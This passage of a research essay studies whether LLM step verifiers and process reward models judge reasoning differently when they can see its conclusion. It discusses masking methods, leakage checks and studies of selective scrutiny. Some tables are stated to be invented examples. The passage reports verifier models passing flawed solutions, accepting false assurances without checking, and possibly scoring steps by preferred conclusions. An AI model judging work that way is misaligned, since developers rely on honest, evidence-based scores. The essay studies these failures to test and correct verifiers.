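| Renamed terms | Everything, with "daxes" in place of "robins" throughout | All of it, but "All daxes have feathers" is neither believable nor unbelievable |
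| Premises only | "All robins are norbs. All plims are norbs. So all robins are plims." | Nothing |

Step 1 is invalid in every row, so a verifier should reject it every time.

Cutting the trace short is only useful with verifiers that let later steps affect the scores of earlier ones, which left-to-right PRMs don't. This affects how to interpret an experiment in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, where Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed different parts of the input to reward models and measured how much the score changed. They used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the score a lot, and they concluded that the final steps play a crucial role. But with a left-to-right PRM, the shortened solution's score is the one the model had already given to the step halfway through. The change is therefore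 the difference between two steps' scores, and it would exist even if the answer affected neither score.

Their results on removing the question are more useful here. When a PRM chose among 16 solutions without seeing the question, its choices were right 66.1% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% when it saw the question. The model that wrote the solutions scored 64.4% without any selection. Deleting the question also changed the scores less than altering the numbers in it did. A tester who wants to hide the target claim should therefore delete it rather than replace it, because a different claim would create a mismatch between the question and the trace, which the verifier may react to.

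The placeholder has to replace every form of the answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) used GPT-4o to mask answers in mathematical reasoning. The prompt covers answers written as numerals, words, fractions, decimals, or with units, as well as phrases such as "the answer is", but excludes places where the reasoning merely repeats the question. The tester should also use the same placeholder throughout. If the third premise said "All plims have X" and step 2 said "So all robins have Y", step 2 would no longer follow.

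Renaming terms hides whether the conclusion is believable and changes nothing else. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses purely abstract syllogisms of this kind as a baseline. It divides a model's accuracy after a correction for belief bias by its accuracy on these syllogisms, so a ratio of 1 means the corrected model does as well as it would with no real-world content to distract it.

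### Scoring a step with only its premises

Showing the verifier only a step and its premises hides the most, but it requires first identifying which earlier lines the step depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models list each step's premises, then used a second prompt to check whether the step was consistent with those premises alone. A missed premise can make a sound step look unsupported, so the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 70B found 96–98% of the premises across four datasets, while Qwen 2.5 7B found 60–73%.

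This method was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than a baseline in which the model saw the question and all the earlier steps. But the baseline also hid the later steps, so the gain isn't evidence that hiding the conclusion helps. It must have come from removing irrelevant earlier text or from splitting the check into separate prompts.

*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, applies the same idea to steps that its main model considers pivotal. The step verifier receives the claim and the full text of the entries it depends on, "and nothing else". It restates the claim, checks whether those entries support it, and tries to derive it another way or test it on special cases. A second verifier then reads the whole solution and works back from the answer.

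*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a formal version, which translates each step into logic and checks whether the established statements entail it. If they neither entail nor contradict the step, a language model searches the context and common sense for extra premises that would make it follow. The conclusion could again influence the result here, because a model may be more likely to supply a missing premise for a claim it would already judge true. For step 1 of the robin argument, adding "All norbs are plims" would make the step follow without contradicting any of the given premises.

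### Comparing scores with the conclusion shown and hidden

Suppose a verifier scores a flawed step 0.62 with the conclusion visible and 0.50 with it hidden. If the difference is larger than the noise, the conclusion has influenced the score. But the tester can't yet tell whether this particular conclusion raised the score or whether any conclusion would have, by making the step's purpose clear.

Answering that also requires testing the opposite conclusion. Suppose the matching step in the opposite trace scores 0.47 with the conclusion visible and also scores 0.50 with it hidden. The verifier then raises the score by 0.12 for one conclusion and lowers it by 0.03 for the other. A swap alone would show the total difference of 0.15, but not that most of it is extra credit for the favoured side. The hidden version serves as a baseline, like Mahoney's third group of reviewers, who rated a paper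 without seeing its results.

A tester can mask the conclusion of any trace a model has written, which gives masking an advantage over a swap when the conclusion has no fair opposite. As with a swap, opposite effects can cancel in an average, so traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers need separate averages.

The edit itself can also affect the scores, because text with an "X" in it looks odd. A good control is to put the placeholder where it leaves the conclusion visible. In the robin argument, the tester could replace "norbs" with "X" and keep "feathers". Any change in the score of step 1 then comes from the odd text, and the tester can subtract it from the change that hiding "feathers" produces.

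### How the conclusion leaks back

Masking the last line does little to hide the answer if earlier lines reveal it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures where a trace first mentions the correct answer. About 36% of traces mentioned it early even when the model writing them hadn't seen it, compared with between 45% and 49% when the model had.

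Testers can search for such mentions automatically. For competition problems with whole-number answers, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the first place where the number appears by itself. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a trace can state the answer in many ways, a judge model finds the first segment that states it in full. As precautions, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) checks its detectors against about 200 hand-labelled candidate sentences and recalculates its main measure without credit from text that had already revealed the answer.

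Such searches find only explicit statements of the answer. A trace can make the answer obvious before stating it, for example with a step such as "dividing 16 and 64 by 16".

The verifier may also solve the problem itself, as graders in the VAIR study often did, and no edit to the trace can prevent that. *Variation in Verification*, which tested 15 models as judges of whole solutions, shows signs of this. The models accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they rejected wrong ones. This is roughly what one would expect if judges solve the problem and compare answers, since a judge that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a correct solution to it. The team therefore looked for solving mistakes in the written checks where judges had rejected correct solutions.

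*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking a solution involves more than solving the problem again. Three models marked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the share of steps they marked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. The second share is easy to match, though, because a model that wrote 70% of its steps correctly can mark 70% correctly by accepting them all. A higher score shows that the model found some of its own errors, but not that checking is easy.

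A tester could use only questions that the verifier can't solve. *Variation in Verification* had each model attempt every problem 64 times, which is enough to identify such questions. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that struggles to judge the answer is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably either. If that is right, the verifier would miss many flaws with or without the conclusion, and the test would be unlikely to detect an effect. Using hard problems whose solutions contain local flaws may be a reasonable compromise, because a verifier can recognise a misapplied rule without being able to finish the solution.

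### Having a model guess the hidden conclusion

As with matched traces, the tester can have another model guess the conclusion from what remains. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* provides a method for this, although Yu and colleagues, who wrote it, wanted to know whether a trace contains enough reasoning to support its answer. Their procedure, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, has three steps:

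1. Delete every exact match of the answer from the trace.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini predict the answer from the remaining trace, once with the question and once without it.
3. Give the trace a score of 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't.

A trace could get a high score just by repeating the question, so a stricter version also removes paraphrases of the question.

A leakage check should compare each guess with the hidden conclusion, because two guesses can agree and both be wrong. It should also include a guess from the question alone. If the guessing model succeeds with only the question, the verifier can probably solve the problem too. If it succeeds with only the trace, the steps reveal the conclusion. The guessing model should be at least as capable as the verifier, or it will miss leaks that the verifier can use.

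With two possible conclusions, such as "fell" and "rose", the success rate gives an estimate of how many masks failed. Suppose a share L of the traces reveal the conclusion and the model guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = L + (1 − L)/2

so L = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% means that about 80% of the masks failed. If hiding the conclusion would change scores by 0.10 on average when the mask works, and failed masks change nothing, the measured difference will be only 0.02. A tester who found no significant difference with such leaky masks would have learned very little.

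The tester can repeat the comparison on the traces where the guesses failed, but these may not be typical. The premises and steps of a sound deduction determine its conclusion, so a capable reader can usually recover it. Yu and colleagues' measure counts a recoverable answer as a sign of *good* reasoning. The traces whose conclusions are hardest to guess will often be vague or broken. For long, sound arguments, the only way to hide the conclusion may be to score each step with only its premises visible.

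### Supplying the correct answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, ran an experiment that looks like a test of masking. They wanted to know whether language models make reasoning errors because they are unsure of the answer. In a pilot study for CRAFT, a method that combines several traces into a better one, four models checked steps from PRMBench with and without the correct answer in the prompt. There were 200 items for each of three kinds of problem: redundant steps, unsound steps, and a third group that includes missing conditions. These are the results for unsound steps:

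| Model | Step accuracy, no answer supplied | Step accuracy, answer supplied | First error found, no answer supplied | First error found, answer supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Across the four models and three kinds of problem, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on redundant steps, where the effect was only 0.05 standard deviations. Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws don't come from uncertainty about the answer.

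This result may be compatible with the VAIR study, where adding 1 to the answer flipped at least half of the verdicts tested, because the two experiments changed different things. Sun and colleagues changed the student's answer, while Ling and colleagues left the traces alone and added a reference answer, so the models could read the trace's own conclusion in both conditions. A model that could already solve the problem would also have learned nothing from the reference.

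The measures also differ, and accuracy can stay the same while a verifier becomes more lenient. If 80% of the steps are valid, and seeing the answer raises the verifier's acceptance rate by 2 percentage points on valid steps and 8 points on invalid ones, accuracy doesn't change. A reference answer might also make a verifier more lenient towards traces that match it and stricter towards traces that don't, which an average over both would hide.

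The pilot suggests that giving a verifier the answer key is a poor way to improve its checking of steps. To find out whether the key biases the checking, a tester would have to independently vary whether the verifier has the key and whether the trace's own answer is right, wrong or hidden. The tester would then compare the verifier's marks on the same flawed step across all six conditions.

### Experts who can see the answer

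People who label reasoning steps usually see the whole solution, including its answer. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports how closely experts' judgements follow that answer. Five language models each wrote solutions to 60 problems, and three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled each of the 300 solutions. The experts marked every step, the intermediate quantities and the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning was sound.

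The judgements of whether an answer was right and whether its solution was sound almost always agreed. The first predicted the second with an area under the ROC curve of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every answer were either right or wrong, this figure would be the average of the share of sound solutions with right answers and the share of unsound solutions with wrong answers.

One explanation is that the experts were biased, and may have been satisfied by a right answer but looked harder for faults behind a wrong one. The other is that sound reasoning and correct answers really go together on these problems. Engineering calculations have definite answers, so a wrong answer means the reasoning contains a mistake, and a conceptual mistake usually leads to a wrong answer.

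The step labels partly support the second explanation. The experts marked 178 steps as incorrect in solutions with right answers, so a right answer didn't stop them from finding errors. All but three were calculation slips, and it is reasonable to call a solution sound despite a rounding mistake that doesn't affect the result. The experts were also very careful in a separate task, certifying the benchmark's problem templates. They solved an example by hand before seeing the official solution, and they rejected every planted defect in all 60 readings.

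But those labels can't settle the question, because they contain only the errors the experts noticed. If a right answer made them overlook a misstated rule, the rule wouldn't be among the 178 steps. Such errors are easy to miss. Gull and colleagues planted 60 of them in clean solutions without changing any digits, and each of four language-model judges recognised at most about a third of them as errors. The experts didn't take this test, so nobody knows how many they would have caught.

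Because the agreement is so close, a verifier that used only the final answer would match the experts' soundness labels almost perfectly, even if the experts were entirely fair. Gull and colleagues therefore compared automatic evaluators on individual steps and intermediate quantities instead.

Blinding some of the labellers would help separate the two explanations. A tester could randomly assign half of them to see one step at a time and record a mark before the next step appears, with the answer last. If the other half, who see everything at once, mark fewer errors than the blinded half in solutions with right answers and more in solutions with wrong ones, the answer is influencing their labels. If the marks barely differ, the correlation is probably real. Blinding will work less well on easy problems, because experts can work out the answers themselves.

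A PRM trained on biased labels can learn the bias, and its biased scores will then count as correct on a benchmark with the same bias. Blinded labels or flaws planted in known places make a safer answer key for testing whether the conclusion affects a verifier.

### What a blinded verifier misses

A verifier can catch some errors only if it sees the conclusion. For example, a solution may correctly calculate a journey time in hours when the question asked for minutes. A final probability of 1.3 proves there was an earlier error, which the verifier may have missed. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a verifier designed for this kind of check. It starts from the final result and traces backwards to see whether the question and established facts justify it, so it can't work if the result is hidden.

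The choice of mask affects whether a verifier can detect a circular argument. If an early step assumes what the trace is supposed to prove, cutting off the ending hides this. Replacing the conclusion with the same placeholder throughout keeps the circularity visible, because "X" appears as both an assumption and the conclusion.

A verifier may misjudge other steps if it can't see where they lead. "Suppose that the square root of 2 is rational" introduces a false claim, but it is a valid first step in a proof by contradiction. Similarly, a model may try x = 5 to see what happens, and a verifier that can't see the next step may mark this as an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *GPRM*. Without later steps, a verifier located the first error in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6%, and missed the error in 13.2%. Showing it the later steps reduced the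 share of wrong locations to 15.7%. The team attributes this largely to detours that make sense only in hindsight.

Later steps usually include the answer, however, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing it. The same may be true of the gain that Zhang, Gao and colleagues obtained by having BiPRM read traces in reverse. Replacing the answer with a placeholder would separate its effect from that of the rest of the later steps, provided they don't otherwise reveal the answer.

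Renaming terms and showing only the premises have drawbacks too. "Robins lay eggs, because they are birds" relies on background knowledge, and nobody can judge the same sentence about daxes. A verifier given only a step's premises should pass step 2 of the robin argument even though step 1 is wrong, so a developer who wants to know which results to trust still needs a second check. Mukherjee and colleagues' method traces the links between steps and flags any valid step that depends on a faulty one.

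A developer can keep most of the benefits of both hiding and showing the conclusion by having the verifier mark the steps before it sees the conclusion, then letting it change its marks afterward. The verifier should justify each change by identifying a specific fault, such as that the answer needed to be in minutes. It shouldn't mark a step wrong just because the answer is wrong.

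## Unequal scrutiny and when it is justified

A verifier that can see an argument's conclusion can treat the argument unfairly by searching harder for errors, holding the steps to a stricter standard, or giving them lower scores without finding anything wrong. Searching harder for errors in an unwelcome argument is much easier to defend than lowering its scores without finding any, so a tester needs to know which of these the verifier is doing.

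### Effort, standard and score

Effort is the amount of checking a verifier does. With a generative verifier, the tester can count the tokens and distinct objections in the written check. Token count alone is a weak measure, since the models in the VAIR study wrote a lot about flawed solutions and then passed them. A left-to-right PRM does the same amount of computation on any two traces of the same length, so its effort can't depend on the conclusion.

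The standard is what a step has to meet before the verifier passes it. Applying a stricter standard to one side is a threshold shift of the kind c measures. Too strict a standard also leads the verifier to object to steps that are fine. To check for this, the tester can have people judge each objection with the conclusion hidden, then compare the share of sound objections on each side.

The score is the verifier's final output. It can differ even when effort and standard are equal, for example if the verifier adjusts its marks at the end to fit its view of the conclusion.

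We can see what unequal checking does by planting the same flaw in both traces of a matched pair and counting how often the verifier catches it on each side. In the invented results below, for two verifiers on 100 pairs, both catch the flaw equally often on the favoured side but differ on the other.

| | Favoured side, both verifiers | Disfavoured side, verifier A | Disfavoured side, verifier B |
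| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average checking length (tokens) | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Distinct objections | 50 | 94 | 140 |
| Planted flaws caught | 45 | 85 | 85 |
| Sound objections (%) | 90 | 90 | 61 |

Verifier A checks the disfavoured side more closely, and its objections are as reliable there as on the favoured side. Verifier B catches the same number of flaws but also makes 55 baseless objections, which suggests it applies a stricter standard. Counting only the planted flaws each verifier catches would hide this difference.

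People put more effort into arguments they disagree with and also judge them more harshly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had 54 students rate short arguments for and against seven positions, such as abolishing the death penalty. The students were told to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, students with strong views took significantly longer to read the arguments they disagreed with, and rated them about half as strong as the ones they agreed with.

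The students then saw some of the conclusions again and had three minutes to list whatever came to mind. They mostly listed refutations when they disagreed with the conclusion. This is evidence of effort but not of a stricter standard, because the students saw the conclusion without an argument and the coders recorded only whether each point supported or opposed it. In a second experiment, people with strong feelings were more likely to repeat one counterargument in different forms, so a tester should count *distinct* objections.

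### False alarms and false assurances

The closest measurements for language models come from computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models decide whether C and C++ code contained a vulnerability. The code came in pairs, one version with a vulnerability and one with it fixed. The models also read notes from a program that analyses code, and Liu and Gao made some of these notes false. A false assurance was a note that the vulnerable version had a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm was a note that the fixed version lacked a check it had.

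This study concerns evidence from a tool, not reasoning steps, so it applies to step verifiers only by analogy. But it does measure whether models look harder at claims that point one way. These are the shares of answers that disputed the false note:

| Model | False alarms disputed (%) | False assurances disputed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 80 | 28 |
| deepseek-flash | 49 | 14 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 26 | 7 |
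| qwen-plus | 36 | 45 |

Six of the seven models other than qwen-plus disputed false alarms more often. Qwen-plus showed the reverse pattern, but the difference could be chance, since it is between 35 of 97 answers and 37 of 83.

Unchallenged false assurances led deepseek-chat to miss more vulnerabilities. It found 64% of the vulnerable functions with false assurances, compared with 75% with true notes about the same operations. False alarms made it more accurate on the fixed functions. It looked for the supposedly missing check, found it, and correctly cleared 79% of these functions, up from 67% with true notes.

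The models' usual verdicts do not fully explain why they disputed alarms more often than assurances. With no notes, deepseek-chat called only 36% of functions vulnerable, so it had more reason to resist alarms. But deepseek-flash called 69% of them vulnerable and still disputed alarms far more often than assurances. Liu and Gao suggest a simpler mechanism, in which models search for a check when told it is missing but stop searching when told it exists. A step such as "we showed above that x is not zero" is a similar assurance, and a step verifier might accept it without looking back at the earlier steps.

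To find out whether the models could have refuted the false assurances, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check every claim in a separate call. The gap in the share of false claims it refuted almost vanished:

| Kind of claim | False claims refuted (%) | True claims refuted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms | 79 | 45 |
| Assurances | 76 | 2 |

They conclude that the original gap came mainly from whether the model checked. The last column complicates this, because the model also refuted 45% of the true alarms, so some of its success against false alarms came from being ready to reject any alarm. Its discrimination, calculated with the formula for d', was about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms. (Some of the true alarms may have described gaps that the model considered harmless.) Making the model check everything therefore evened out its effort, but it still applied a different standard to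 each kind of claim.

Matched traces also avoid a confound. Refuting an alarm requires finding one line of code, whereas refuting an assurance requires showing that no such line exists. When a tester plants the same flaw in both traces, the flaw should be equally hard to find in each.

### The argument for checking some traces harder

Unequal effort is not always a fault. The argument for it goes like this:

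1. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false, at least one of its steps is invalid.
2. So a given step is more likely to be invalid in a trace with a false conclusion than in one with a true conclusion.
3. Checking a step costs time or computation, and the verifier has a limited amount of both.
4. A check is worth more when it is more likely to find an error.
5. So the verifier should spend more on checking traces with false conclusions.

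The difference in probability can be large. Suppose there are 10,000 traces from true premises, each with five steps, and each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 7,738 of the traces contain no errors and end in the right answer. Suppose 10% of the 2,262 flawed traces, or 226, also reach the right answer. That makes 7,964 traces with right answers and 2,036 with wrong ones.

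Step 3, for example, is wrong in 500 traces, of which 450 end in a wrong answer and 50 in the right one. So

P(step 3 is wrong, given a wrong answer) = 450 / 2,036 = 22%

P(step 3 is wrong, given a right answer) = 50 / 7,964 = 0.6%

The figures are the same for each of the other steps. If a check catches 80% of errors, it is worth running on a wrong-answer trace when catching an error is worth at least about 6 times the effort of the check. On a right-answer trace, catching an error would have to be worth about 200 times that effort.

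Edwards and Smith defend their students' extra effort in much the same way. Looking for a fallacy takes work, so it makes sense to look only when there is a good chance of finding one. They point out that scientists also recheck their procedure when an experiment fails but not when it comes out as predicted. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, likewise treats how much scrutiny to apply as a practical question, which can depend on whether the reader has a flight to catch. He doesn't think scientists are unreasonable to spend more effort on results that their theories fail to explain.

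*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, describes him as holding that selective scrutiny is rational. Kelly is more guarded in his own paper, where he leaves open whether what is reasonable for a mature science is also reasonable for one person with an opinion.

These numbers depend on how often flawed traces reach the right answer. If half of them did instead of a tenth, the 22% would not change, but the 0.6% would rise to 2.8%. In some real collections, flawed reasoning is much more common among right answers. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, for example, GPT-4 rejected the reasoning behind most of the right answers, so a verifier that skimmed those solutions would miss many flaws.

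Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because the value of a check depends on how the developer will use the result. A developer who wants to find *where* a trace went wrong, perhaps to produce step labels, should concentrate on wrong-answer traces. But a developer who plans to discard those traces gains nothing by checking them. The errors that matter to that developer are in the 226 flawed traces with right answers, and only a check of the steps can find them. So even when the probabilities are right, it may be better to concentrate on the favoured side, the right-answer traces.

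### When the verifier is wrong about the answer

The verifier in the example has an answer key. Without one, it can only estimate whether the answer is right, and the case for unequal effort weakens as that estimate becomes less reliable. Suppose the verifier judges answers correctly 80% of the time, regardless of the steps. A given step then has an 11% chance of being wrong if the verifier judges the answer wrong, and a 1.9% chance if it judges the answer right. If its judgment is no better than a coin toss, both figures are 5%, and there is no reason to check one side harder.

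The real situation could be worse, because the verifier may share the trace's mistake. A verifier that applies a false rule will reach the same wrong answer as a trace that uses that rule. It will then judge the answer correct and check that trace least, although the trace contains the kind of error the verifier is bad at detecting.

On contested questions, the verifier's opinion helps only if it is a well-grounded belief rather than a preference. Edwards and Smith attach the same condition to their defence. They assume that people formed their prior beliefs by a sound process, and they doubt that this always holds for subjects like abortion and gay rights.

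Even when there is good reason to think a conclusion is false, the error may be in a premise. A verifier that searches the steps until it finds a fault may then mark a valid inference as wrong.

### What the conclusion can reveal about a step

There is a serious argument that the conclusion can justify scoring a step lower, not just checking it more closely. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) tested advanced science students and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Koehler found that a Bayesian analysis might justify this pattern, though he also gave reasons not to use such an approach in judging science.

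A small invented example shows how the justification could work. A reader is 90% sure that a treatment works. Half of all studies are good and reach the true answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. Before reading the methods, the reader should think that a study is good with probability

- 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) = 62%, if it finds that the treatment works
- 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) = 26%, if it finds that the treatment doesn't work

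(A good study finds that the treatment works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.)

So the result is evidence about the quality of the study. But once the reader sees in the methods that the researchers assigned patients at random, the result adds nothing more on that point. Belief affected the specific, analytical judgements of Koehler's participants less than their general ones. That fits this reasoning, although it doesn't prove that they were reasoning this way.

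Judging a step is more like judging a study's randomisation than judging the study as a whole. Whether the step follows depends only on the premises, the earlier steps and the step itself, which are all on the page.

Kelly makes a similar point with two versions of a story about Cebes, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument because he thinks the conclusion is false and so the argument must contain a flaw. In the other, the same suspicion leads him to examine the argument more closely, and he finds a word that changes its meaning partway through. Kelly thinks only the second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument. The ambiguity would be just as good a reason if someone who believed in immortal souls had found it.

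Kelly's case against the other Cebes turns on the order of evidence. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree. Someone who dismisses whatever conflicts with their current belief will end up agreeing with the expert they happened to hear first. Kelly argues that the same problem affects a milder policy, which Lord, Ross and Lepper defended, of giving less weight to studies that conflict with a well-supported belief. (A consistent Bayesian avoids it by also revising the rating of the first study when the second one contradicts it.)

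Verifiers still make mistakes even when the solution includes everything needed to check it. Suppose that in the five-step example, a check catches 80% of invalid steps and wrongly faults 5% of valid ones, and the verifier finds nothing wrong in any of the five steps. Given that the answer is right, each step has about a 0.1% chance of being invalid. Given that the answer is wrong, that chance is about 20%. If the verifier has been told whether the answer is right, a score meant to be the probability that a step is correct should therefore be about 0.999 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, even though the checks and their results are the same.

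This probability is correct, but it is a poor reason to lower the step scores. The 20% applies equally to all five steps, so it doesn't help locate the error. Giving every step 0.8 would penalise about four sound steps for each bad one, and training a model on those scores would discourage valid reasoning. Developers who also score the answer separately would count the answer twice.

It would be better to score each step on its merits and report separately that the trace contains an error the verifier couldn't find. Kelly allows for this kind of verdict. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries were justified in concluding that his arguments were flawed, even if they couldn't say where. They could reject a whole argument without being entitled to blame any particular step.

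### Errors that nobody looks for

A verifier's objections can all be valid and its results still misleading overall. Suppose it checks 100 arguments for each side of a contested policy, and half of each set is flawed. It never faults a sound argument, but it catches 40% of the flawed ones on the side it favours and 80% on the other.

| | Favoured side | Disfavoured side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound arguments passed | 50 | 50 |
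| Flawed arguments caught | 20 | 40 |
| Flawed arguments passed | 30 | 10 |
| Total passed | 80 | 60 |

Every rejection is correct, but 80 arguments remain on one side and 60 on the other. Someone who counted them would conclude that the favoured side had the better case, even though the two sides started out equal. If a developer trained the next verifier on the remaining arguments, that verifier might favour the same side even more strongly.

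The same thing can happen with explanations. Kelly describes two people who learn that a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. The one who believes in deterrence accepts it as the explanation, while the one who doesn't looks for another and may well find a good one. An alternative explanation is a legitimate objection to a step that draws a probable conclusion from evidence. But a verifier that looks for alternatives only when it is biased against the conclusion will overstate the evidence for the conclusions it favours.

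Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. He is more forgiving of people who are unaware of it, since they can only go by the evidence they have. A developer who has found unequal catch rates in a matched-trace test is no longer unaware.

Those catch rates can also be used to estimate how many errors the verifier missed. If it catches 40% of planted flaws on the favoured side and has caught 20 natural flaws there, there were probably about 50 natural flaws, and about 30 remain in the arguments it passed. This estimate works only if natural flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones. On contested questions, it is simpler to require the same checks on both sides. Where there is an answer key and a developer has good reason to check wrong-answer traces harder, the developer can estimate how many errors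 the lighter checking misses by thoroughly checking a random sample of right-answer traces.

### Letting the conclusion direct the search

Kelly's two versions of Cebes suggest that a step verifier may use the conclusion to decide where to look for errors, but should lower a step's score only after identifying a fault. It must be possible to describe the fault using only the premises, the earlier steps and the step itself. For a deductive step, the fault could be a case where everything before the step is true but the step is false.

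Putting this rule in the verifier's instructions may not be enough. Liu and Gao reworded the tool's assurances as claims to verify. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose the method, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the model which claims the code contradicted. In a test that Liu and Gao specified in advance, this method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

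A developer could enforce the rule for step scores in a similar way, though nobody in these studies has tried it. When the verifier lowers a score, a separate model would receive the step, the lines it depends on and the alleged fault, but not the conclusion. If that model can't confirm the fault, the step would get its original score back. The same procedure should apply when a verifier withdraws an objection after seeing where the argument leads. Sometimes the withdrawal is justified, as when the verifier objected to the opening assumption of a proof by contradiction. But the objection should stand if the verifier's only reason for withdrawing it is that the answer came out right.
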